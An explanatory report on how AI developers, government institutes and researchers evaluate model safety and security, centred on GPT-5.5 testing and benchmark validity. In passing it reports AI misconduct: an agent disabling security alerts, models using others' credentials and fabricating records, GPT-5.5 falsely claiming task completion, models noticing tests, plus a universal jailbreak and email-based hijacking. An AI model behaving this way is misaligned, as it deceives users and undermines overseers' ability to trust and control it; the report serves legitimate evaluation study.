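# Evaluating AI safety and security: the problems that companies, researchers and government agencies share

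## What is a safety or security evaluation, and who carries one out?

An AI safety or security evaluation is a defined test or set of tests that gives evidence about what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what someone else can make it do. Most of the tested systems run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can now write software, search the web and work through long tasks with little help. Evaluators give the system questions or staged situations, record its responses, and judge them against a standard.

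Evaluation results help developers (companies that train and release AI models) decide whether and how to release a model. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), if a model does well on tests of hacking or biology, the developer may make it refuse certain requests from the general public. If the tests find lying, or actions that nobody assigned, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. These decisions therefore depend heavily on the quality of the tests. Anthropic, in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), admits that when it calls one of its Claude models safer than the last, it means that the model scored better on tests somebody built. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading an evaluation the way a biologist reads a lab paper, by asking what the testers measured and what claims that measurement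 supports.

Communities use different vocabulary, so two organisations can both report "safety evaluations" and have measured quite different things. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (2024) noted that AI researchers, software engineers and governance specialists meant different things by "evaluation", "testing" and "assessment". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines an evaluation as one test inside a larger assessment, which may also draw on interviews and documents. Anthropic uses "safety evaluation" only for tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, which excludes tests of specific skills. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), by contrast, puts tests of dangerous skills at the centre of its safety work.

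### The main kinds

A capability test measures what a model can do. Like a school exam, it might consist of a hundred science questions with an answer key. Testers often use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that they can compare models. For safety, the relevant skills are those a criminal could use, and a high score is a reason to take precautions.

Safeguards are those precautions: training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring what it does. A safeguard test measures how well they hold. A tester might pose as a novelist who needs a working poison for a plot, get a refusal, and then make the same request in smaller pieces. This kind of adversarial testing is called red-teaming, and Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* lists role-play, misleading instructions and repeated questioning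 among the methods. A model can be capable of explaining how to make the poison and still reliably refuse, so neither a capability score nor a safeguard score can replace the other.

Tests of a model's tendencies, or "propensities", examine what it does when it could act in more than one way. For example, an assistant asked to book a table at a restaurant whose booking page is down might report the problem or claim to have made the booking. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes several ways to measure such tendencies. The company keeps fixed sets of test situations, some of which check whether a model hides an obstacle from the user. It also monitors models at real work, and has disclosed a case in which an agent switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. Finally, it gives other AI agents a large amount of computing power to search for situations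 in which the model misbehaves. These searches have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Fixed tests mostly catch failures that somebody has already thought of, while monitoring is limited to failures that arise in real work and that the monitors can detect.

An agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal, and an agent test gives it a job to do in a working environment. Anthropic's engineering guidance gives the example of a customer-support agent tested on refunds, cancellations and escalations. The label describes the form of the test, so an agent test may measure skill (can it process the refund?) or tendency (does it invent a refund policy to please an angry customer?). *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent that succeeds once and fails intermittently may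 be unacceptable even if its average score is good.

An uplift study measures how much an AI model helps people do a task, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. Suppose forty volunteers have to repair a washing machine, twenty with an AI assistant and twenty with an ordinary internet search. If twelve succeed in the first group and eight in the second, the estimated uplift is 60% minus 40%, or 20 percentage points. The comparison group matters because a model may give excellent instructions that anyone could have found without it. With groups this small, though, chance alone could easily produce such a gap.

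### Safety questions and security questions

A safety question concerns the harm a system could do or help someone do. A security question concerns what an attacker could do to the system: trick it, take control of it, or steal it. Take an assistant that reads a person's email. Whether it gives dangerous advice about medicines is a safety matter. Whether a stranger can send a message with hidden instructions that make it forward the whole inbox is a security matter. Theft of the model itself calls for a different sort of test, one that examines the developer's computers and staff, since questioning the model won't reveal much about either. (Confusingly, a "cyber evaluation" usually measures how well a model attacks other people's computers, which makes it a safety test on a security subject.)

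One test often evaluates both safety and security, because an attacker's success can lead directly to harm. OpenAI reports that experts at UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that gets past a model's safeguards across many requests. It drew out forbidden hacking help across the malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied. This was a security failure because the attack broke a defence, and a safety failure because the model then helped with hacking. OpenAI also tests whether its agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. An agent that does so has a bad tendency and is easy to hijack.

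### The model and the system

The model is the trained network, and the system is the model together with its tools, instructions, filters and monitoring. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) stresses that people use the system, not the model alone. Anthropic's November 2026 releases, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, illustrate the difference. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that they are the same underlying model, but that Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. An evaluator whose test of Fable ended in refusals would therefore not learn what the shared model knows, nor would testing Mythos show them how well Fable's stricter safeguards work.

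The system includes the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts during a task. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises with a harness that preserved the relevant context as the work went on, even though the model itself was unchanged. This is why Anthropic says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

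### Who does the testing

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal innovation department (ISED), lists four groups of testers: developers, government agencies, independent researchers and third-party evaluators.

Developers still do much of the evaluation themselves. Business Standard reports that OpenAI combines automated tests with expert review under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. Google DeepMind combines automated tests with red-teaming by specialist staff. Anthropic has a Frontier Red Team. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* described one of its members launching a thousand copies of a model at once in 2024, each instructed to break into a simulated target. Developers occasionally test each other's models too. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests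 on the other's public models.

Government institutes are public bodies set up to test advanced AI or to work out how others should test it. UK AISI began building its testing team in November 2023 and changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. When CAISI released draft guidance on benchmark testing for public comment in early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* noted that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The European Commission has its AI Office, France has INESIA, and Singapore, Japan and Canada each have an AI safety institute. These governments and several others cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).

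University researchers build many of the public tests and criticise evaluation methods. Stanford's *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) ran 24 language models through the same five benchmarks, which covered risks from fraud to harassment, because developers had been choosing their own, often narrow, sets of tests. Of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. A Princeton group studies how reliably agents perform and sent its findings to CAISI in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

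Independent evaluators, also called third-party evaluators, are organisations outside the developer. Beth Barnes founded the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in 2022 after leaving OpenAI. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported that she did so partly because she felt the field needed a neutral tester. METR is best known for estimating the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, measured by how long they take humans. Apollo Research, a British organisation, tests whether models deceive or deliberately underperform, among other things. SecureBio specialises in biology. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Most such evaluators work from outside the developer, but Anthropic announced in September 2026 that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work within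 the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a more restrictive pilot at OpenAI.

### One evaluation, from question to decision

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and worries that someone without hacking skills could use it to break into company networks. The steps below follow *Best Practice*, a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science for third-party evaluators who run automated tests, and add points from developers' own guidance.

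Evaluators begin by stating the claim they want to test. It should be specific enough for a test to support or undermine, such as "With ordinary hacking tools and a fixed budget, the model can take over a small company network without human help." If the claim is as vague as "The model is dangerous at hacking", almost any score will seem to confirm it. OpenAI sorts claims into those about capability, those about safeguards and those that compare models, and each kind needs a different set-up.

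Next they choose tasks that match the claim. Here that means practice networks with known weaknesses. Some models should succeed at the tasks and others fail, and there should preferably be results from human professionals for comparison. The tasks or their answers may already be in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination, which inflates the score. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* covers a testing programme in which NIST tries to prevent this by keeping the test data inaccessible to the models.

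The third step is to set up the harness. The evaluators write the instructions, connect the tools, limit the computing time, decide whether to leave the safeguards on, and isolate the setup from real computers. They try out different settings on one portion of the tasks and keep another portion for the final score. A missing file or a tool that crashes can look exactly like a lack of skill. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* notes that a failure may reflect "a broken harness rather than a capability gap".

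They then run the test on a handful of tasks to catch errors before running it in full. They give the model several attempts at each task because its answers vary from one attempt to the next. They log everything, including the exact version of the model. Even so, the company that hosts the model may serve it in a degraded form, and the average score alone may not reveal this.

Scoring is simple when a program can check whether the agent got into the network. For written answers, evaluators often use a second language model as the grader and compare a sample of its marks with human ones. The score also depends on how many attempts are allowed. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds one time in five scores 20% on single attempts and about 89% when one success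 in ten attempts is enough. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the lower one to someone who gets a single attempt. Because a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe if testers counted only harmful answers, Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks them to measure needless refusals as well.

Somebody should read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did, before anyone trusts the number. The transcripts may show that the model never attacked the network but found a solution file a technician had left behind, or that it remarked that the network looked like a test. The Network recommends automated scanners when there is too much for people to read, but a model may recognise a test without saying so, and then the transcript gives no clear sign.

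The report should show an outsider what the evaluators tested, what settings and budget they used, and how uncertain the result is. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, which estimates how the model would do on similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%. A similar calculation for a rival with 87 correct answers gives roughly 79% to 92%, so the four-point lead may be luck. If the report gives only the two scores, readers may rank the models anyway. Some details should stay private, such as a working method of attack.

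The last step is to decide whether to release the model, add safeguards and test again, or hold it back. This is the step most easily left to judgement after the results are in. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had expert teams work with the model on scientific problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't crossed the company's second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody had made clear how high a number would have changed the conclusion.

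## How do companies, government institutes and researchers differ in the way they test?

The four groups run similar tests for different reasons. A developer has to decide whether to release a model, and with what restrictions. A government institute advises ministers and security agencies on what the model could mean for the country. University researchers look for results that other people can repeat, and independent evaluators check whether a developer's claims about its model are accurate. These reasons affect which risks each group looks at, what access it needs and how much it publishes.

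Developers test against thresholds in their own safety frameworks. At OpenAI, a model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended systems without human help. The level below, "High", also calls for extra safeguards. Developers can also run tests that no outsider could. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the test report released with the model, OpenAI took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each. The company estimated that about 0.056% of replies might break its harassment policy before any filters were applied.

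Government institutes can call on people with classified knowledge. CAISI has a mandate to develop and run evaluations with the American defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. However, outsiders learn little about some of this work. For GPT-5.5, CAISI and its government partners tested whether the model could help biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. OpenAI reported that CAISI saw no broad increase in dangerous capability over a version of GPT-5 trained to be helpful without refusing, but it didn't publish the scenarios.

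University researchers mostly work with open models or public interfaces, so they tend to publish their tests. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known weaknesses in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. CAISI rebuilt the test in Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, and ran it on American and Chinese models. Publishing a test allows this kind of reuse, but developers may also train on it, deliberately or by accident.

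Independent evaluators often get more access than academics, if the developer agrees. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer restrictions), the raw text of the model's reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the resulting post. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's past evaluations and marks which ones involved the developer. METR's 2025 reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models did not involve the developers.

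| | Developers | Government institutes | University researchers | Independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Decide on release and safeguards | Inform governments | Produce findings others can repeat | Check developers' claims |
| **Risks covered** | The widest range, from bias to cyberattacks | Mainly hacking, biology and safeguards | Whatever the researcher studies | Usually a speciality, such as biology or deception |
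| **Access** | All versions, user data and internal code | Pre-release versions, some with fewer refusals; downloaded open models | Public interfaces and open models | Pre-release versions, some with filters off or reasoning visible |
| **Methods** | Automated tests, red-teaming, replayed conversations | Practice networks, expert probing, private benchmarks | Public benchmarks, studies of method | Their own test suites, expert conversations, transcript review |
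| **Time before release** | All of development | Often about a week | Usually none | From under a week to about three weeks |
| **Publication** | System cards | Full reports on some models, summaries in system cards for others | Papers, code and often the tests | Their own reports, or summaries in system cards |

### GPT-5.5: one model, several testers

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, after its own staff and several outside organisations had tested it. Work by four of these testers shows how much the results depend on the question being tested and the access the tester has.

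**OpenAI** asked whether the model had crossed a threshold in its framework. It had set the threshold for some biology tests in advance, a step Mowshowitz found missing from Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2. OpenAI would have investigated further if the score on a set of biochemistry tests had risen by 30% from the previous model, but it rose from 30.97% to 32.32%.

In cybersecurity, GPT-5.5 completed 14 of OpenAI's 15 practice-network scenarios, where one success in 16 attempts was enough to pass. OpenAI also gave it a large computing budget and had it spend days looking for weaknesses in widely used software, including browsers. The model found credible leads but never produced a complete working attack, so OpenAI rated it High rather than Critical. This failure is weaker evidence than a success would be, because a different harness or a bigger budget might have turned one of the leads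 into an attack.

**UK AISI** tested how well GPT-5.5 could attack computers and how well OpenAI's safeguards would stop someone from using that skill. For the first test, it had a version representative of the launch model and another that refused less often. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the institute's expert-level tasks within five attempts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. The margins of error were about 13 and 20 percentage points, so the real gap could be much smaller. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. But the attack began inside the network, which had no active defenders, so the result can't show how the model would fare against a company with good security.

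UK AISI's experts needed six hours to develop the universal jailbreak described in the previous section. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it gave UK AISI prevented the institute from verifying the final set-up. UK AISI therefore showed that an earlier defence had failed but couldn't determine whether the one customers got was any better. OpenAI says that the final version blocked every verified serious jailbreak from separate campaigns by outside red-teamers. This is good evidence that the safeguards stop those attacks, but much weaker evidence that they would stop attacks nobody has tried yet. OpenAI gives no dates for UK AISI's work.

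**Apollo Research** tested whether GPT-5.5 deceives people, sabotages work or deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). It had access to a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) representative of the final one, and OpenAI says Apollo has been able to read its models' reasoning in evaluations since GPT-5. In one test, Apollo gave the model a reason to score below 50%. The model still scored 99.6%, showing no sign of sandbagging, although it often remarked that it was being tested. The worst result came from an impossible programming task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

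In *Scheming research*, a page that collects its findings, Apollo Research's overall conclusion is that it found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm than from the models it used as baselines. It reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol in July, again relative to baselines. Such comparisons can't show whether the baselines were safe enough, and a series of small increases in risk could all pass. In Apollo's tests of the ability to sabotage work, GPT-5.5 scored an average of 0.67, compared with 0.61 and 0.55 for the strongest baselines. OpenAI doesn't say how long Apollo had for testing.

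SecureBio tested what the model knew about hazardous biology, whether it could use that knowledge in longer tasks, and how willing it was to help. From 2 to 9 April, it had access to two pre-release checkpoints with the biological content filters switched off. On SecureBio's practical virology test, which has 322 questions about laboratory work, the model scored 52.0%, higher than any of the human experts who had taken it. Three SecureBio biologists also spent about 22 hours talking with the models.

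SecureBio tested the model with its filters off, but the model still refused so often in a protein-design exercise that SecureBio could conclude little about its skill at the task. CAISI was better placed to measure skill because it had a checkpoint with reduced refusals. SecureBio also didn't systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards, and it noticed that some refusals still contained useful information.

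OpenAI's system card also gives a more favourable account of the checkpoints than the report by SecureBio, the evaluator. OpenAI writes that the checkpoints had stronger guardrails against giving actionable help than its previous leading model. SecureBio calls their behaviour consistent with earlier models such as GPT-5.4, and adds that a direct comparison of refusal rates wouldn't be fair because GPT-5.4's filters had been on.

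### How long outside testers get

Six of SecureBio's eight days were weekdays. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators had disclosed for other models. The details need some caution because an AI model did much of the research and miclchen only spot-checked it. The list also omits the many models whose testing periods were undisclosed.

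| Model | Evaluator | Reported time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, describes at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, as appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers. Of the periods in the table, only METR's three weeks with GPT-5 come close. Even these periods may overstate the actual testing time, since miclchen points out that access seven days before launch doesn't guarantee seven days of testing.

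A short testing period limits both what evaluators can look for and how thoroughly they look. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch and a second one two days later. It decided that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. An evaluator with a week can run its existing tests, but if the model does something strange on the second day, the evaluator may not have time to build a test that would explain it.

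### When the evaluator doesn't need permission

The developer has much less control when the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. CAISI has published a series of evaluations of such models from China. The series began with a report on DeepSeek in 2025, followed that November by a test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. With these models, the agency can choose when to test, publish what it likes and compare its results with the developer's.

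In spring 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. DeepSeek's own results had put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI placed it near GPT-5, which was eight months old. To rule out a faulty set-up, the agency first reproduced DeepSeek's result on a public science test. It had also committed to using its full set of benchmarks rather than choosing among them based on the results.

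CAISI combined the scores using item response theory, a method from exam research that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. Here the students are models and the questions are benchmark tasks. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

*p*<sub>ij</sub> = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>),

where θ<sub>i</sub> is the model's ability, δ<sub>j</sub> is the task's difficulty, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. On the scale that CAISI derived from this, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This means that GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task (the odds being the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

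A single score for ability hides large differences between tests. DeepSeek's model scored 96% or 97% on the three mathematics tests, close to the American models. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it solved 44% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 78%. The overall gap therefore depends on how many tests of each sort CAISI includes and how it weights them. CAISI gave the five fields equal weight, which is reasonable, but someone who cared mainly about mathematics would see almost no gap.

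The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* criticised the report for suggesting that the gap was widening, when an index by the company Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady. The article added that CAISI probably had a political agenda. CAISI does have a mandate to represent American interests abroad, so it is sensible to look for bias. But its later results don't show the gap continuing to grow. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that Chinese model level with GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and its hacking ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

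CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 for hacking skill, safeguards and resistance to hijacking (attacks that plant instructions in the emails or documents an agent reads). Z.ai, the developer, had published results for coding but for none of these. The model resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models and refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused tasks that involved developing an attack step by step. CAISI warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards altogether. Its report came out three weeks after the release, by which time anyone could have downloaded the model.

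The institutes were faster with Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026 with a plan to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July and found the model better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models. Testing so soon meant covering less, because the way Moonshot hosted the model restricted the agencies to a few tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone.

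When a government buys AI, it has the more practical task of finding out whether a particular product will do a particular job safely. In the US, for example, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies. NIST says the agreement will support evaluation during procurement for USAi, a service that offers AI models to federal staff. The agreement alone does not show that the tests are demanding or that a bad result would stop a purchase.

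### What the sectors disagreed about in 2024

In December 2024, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop on AI testing for people from universities, government and companies. Participants mostly agreed that red-teaming involves acting as an adversary, though a few thought even this was too narrow. They also acknowledged that nobody had established best practices for it. According to CSET (2025), people used "red-teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", which means finding out what a model can do. Their purposes also varied by sector, as a company might want to stop its product from giving false or banned answers, while a national security body cared about harm to society as a whole.

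CSET found that people often took "we red-teamed the model" as an assurance of safety. Red-teaming can prove that a model has weaknesses, but not that it has none. Most exercises also tested the model without the other software it would work with. Because companies published little about their methods, nobody could tell whether one system had been red-teamed better than another.

In its 2026 guidance for outside evaluators, OpenAI separates capability tests from safeguard tests and asks that reports state which safeguards were on and how much effort the attackers put in. CSET had suggested that testers compare a model with and without its protections, and for GPT-5.5 the two government institutes received versions with different levels of refusal. UK AISI tested the safeguards while the model worked as an agent, which is closer to real use than a single question and answer.

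However, OpenAI says the guidance doesn't settle how outsiders should test a model's tendencies, which are a large part of what Apollo examines. Developers also influence what outsiders find. CSET had warned that a company's predictions about harm determine whom it recruits as testers and what it asks them to try. UK AISI measured its jailbreak of GPT-5.5 against malicious requests that OpenAI supplied, so the result covers the kinds of misuse that OpenAI had thought of.

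### Do the groups complement each other?

Defenders of the present arrangement can point to a sensible division of labour, in which the developer knows the model, the institutes know about national threats, and specialists such as SecureBio know their field. GLM-5.2 is a good example, since there would have been no official figures on its safeguards without CAISI, while GPT-5.5 is a more mixed example.

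At least four organisations tested GPT-5.5's hacking skills: OpenAI, UK AISI, CAISI and the security company Irregular. All of them found it stronger than earlier models, but they disagreed about how much. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's average success rate on Irregular's long attack scenarios was 26%, up from 9% for GPT-5.4. CAISI's experts, who probed the model by hand, saw only a marginal increase over GPT-5.3-Codex.

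This duplication was useful because any one of those results alone would have given a misleadingly simple answer. It would have been more useful if the testers had shared some tasks. They used different exercises, numbers of attempts and older models for comparison, so nobody can tell why their results disagree.

Assessments of Kimi K3 also differed in emphasis. The two institutes stressed how far it was behind the best models, while Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* emphasised that the gap might be shrinking on some long tasks. Both can be true, because a large gap can still be shrinking.

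The outside evaluations in the GPT-5.5 system card cover only biology, hacking, safeguards and deception. OpenAI alone reported on bias, factual errors and conversations with people in distress, although far more users will encounter these than attempts to make bioweapons. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that followed OpenAI's policy fell from 97.7% for GPT-5.4 to 93.7% for GPT-5.5. No outside evaluator in the card examined whether that drop would matter to real users.

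OpenAI was also the only organisation in the card to test AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to do the research that produces better AI, which it treats as one of the most severe risks in its framework. One of its four tests used public data-science competitions, which outsiders could also run. The other three used code, bugs and delays from OpenAI's own projects, so they are realistic but outsiders can't repeat them. On 41 bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5%. The sentence in which OpenAI rules out the High level for self-improvement refers to the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. This looks like text left over from the earlier card, an error that an outside evaluator with the same evidence might have caught.

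By the summer, outside testing covered more areas. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists UK AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor its reasoning, as well as Apollo's tests for sandbagging. Self-improvement is harder for outsiders to assess because the best evidence is inside the companies. METR has proposed to work with developers to measure how much AI is speeding up their research, and to publish its findings.

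## Do the tests measure the risks they are meant to measure?

GPT-5.5's testers most wanted to know things like how much more likely a deadly attack becomes once the public can use the model. None of them could measure that, so they measured something related, such as the model's answers to virology questions or its progress through a practice network. How much those results mean depends on the test's construct validity (how well it measures what it is meant to measure) and external validity (how well the result holds outside the test).

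For example, a written driving test would have poor construct validity as a test of the rules of the road if half its questions were about the history of cars. A test with questions only about the rules could measure that knowledge well but still be a poor predictor of how people drive, if those who passed kept crashing.

### Biology: from quiz questions to the laboratory

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) covers how eight AI companies tested for biological risk. Benchmarks with automatically marked answers made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

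The most common benchmarks differ a lot in how closely they match the danger. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, many of which reminded Ho and Berg of a science quiz. In one part of LAB-Bench, models look for errors that the benchmark's creators inserted into published laboratory instructions. A would-be attacker could download the correct instructions, so it is unclear what a high score means for safety. SecureBio's virology test, which covers how to rescue laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, is more relevant. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on it, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

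By mid-2025, the best models scored close to full marks on most published biology benchmarks, though not yet on the virology test. Researchers call this saturation, because the scores no longer separate the best models from one another. Ho and Berg write that a low score on such a test is a good sign that a model poses little extra risk, while a high score is ambiguous. Developers therefore can't use a saturated test to rule out danger, because every new model scores high.

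People who doubt that AI will help amateurs make bioweapons have two main objections to these tests. They argue that laboratory work requires hands-on skill that nobody can learn from text, and a laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg thought both objections were partly valid, but noted that virologists don't rank hands-on skill far above the other obstacles and that many people already have access to a laboratory. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to show whether AI could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, so Anthropic had been right to add stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

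*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the first objection with people working in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were switched off. Participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

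Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had registered completion of these tasks in advance as the study's main outcome.

Nine successes among 153 people are too few to prove that AI didn't help. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

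Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be. However, other measures also suggest that AI helped. People with AI had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Someone with more than eight weeks might turn such a head start into a finished product.

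The trial also suggests why a model can beat experts on a benchmark and still be of limited use to a beginner. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong. In the DNA task, models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

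The trial may overstate what a real amateur could do, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to join the steps into one continuous project. But it may also understate the danger, because a determined attacker would have more time, more motivation and perhaps more than four hours' training in how to use AI. The models are also old now, as OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new one before the trial had finished.

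Anthropic's exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 in autumn 2026 used a much newer model and expert teams, but it relied on people's judgement of what they could have done without AI. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of the 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Hong's trial is a reason for caution about such estimates, because over the weeks people without AI became more confident that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less confident that it did. Experts may judge this better than novices, but measuring how much the model helped requires a comparison group.

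### Faults in the benchmarks

Biology is typical in this respect. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The experts looked at what each benchmark's creators wanted to measure, what tasks they chose, how they scored the answers and what they then claimed.

About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is one example, which is a problem for safety testing. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

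Bean and colleagues also explain how questions chosen for convenience can give misleading results. If researchers take problems from a mathematics exam that bans calculators, the examiners will have picked numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles harder numbers. A required answer format can also distort the result, because a model may be able to solve a problem but fail to format the answer as required.

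The review's percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also covers conference papers rather than the private tests of developers and government institutes, which could be better or worse but which outsiders cannot check.

Even a sensible benchmark can contain faulty questions, or questions that models have already seen. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, had both faults. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of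 coding ability.

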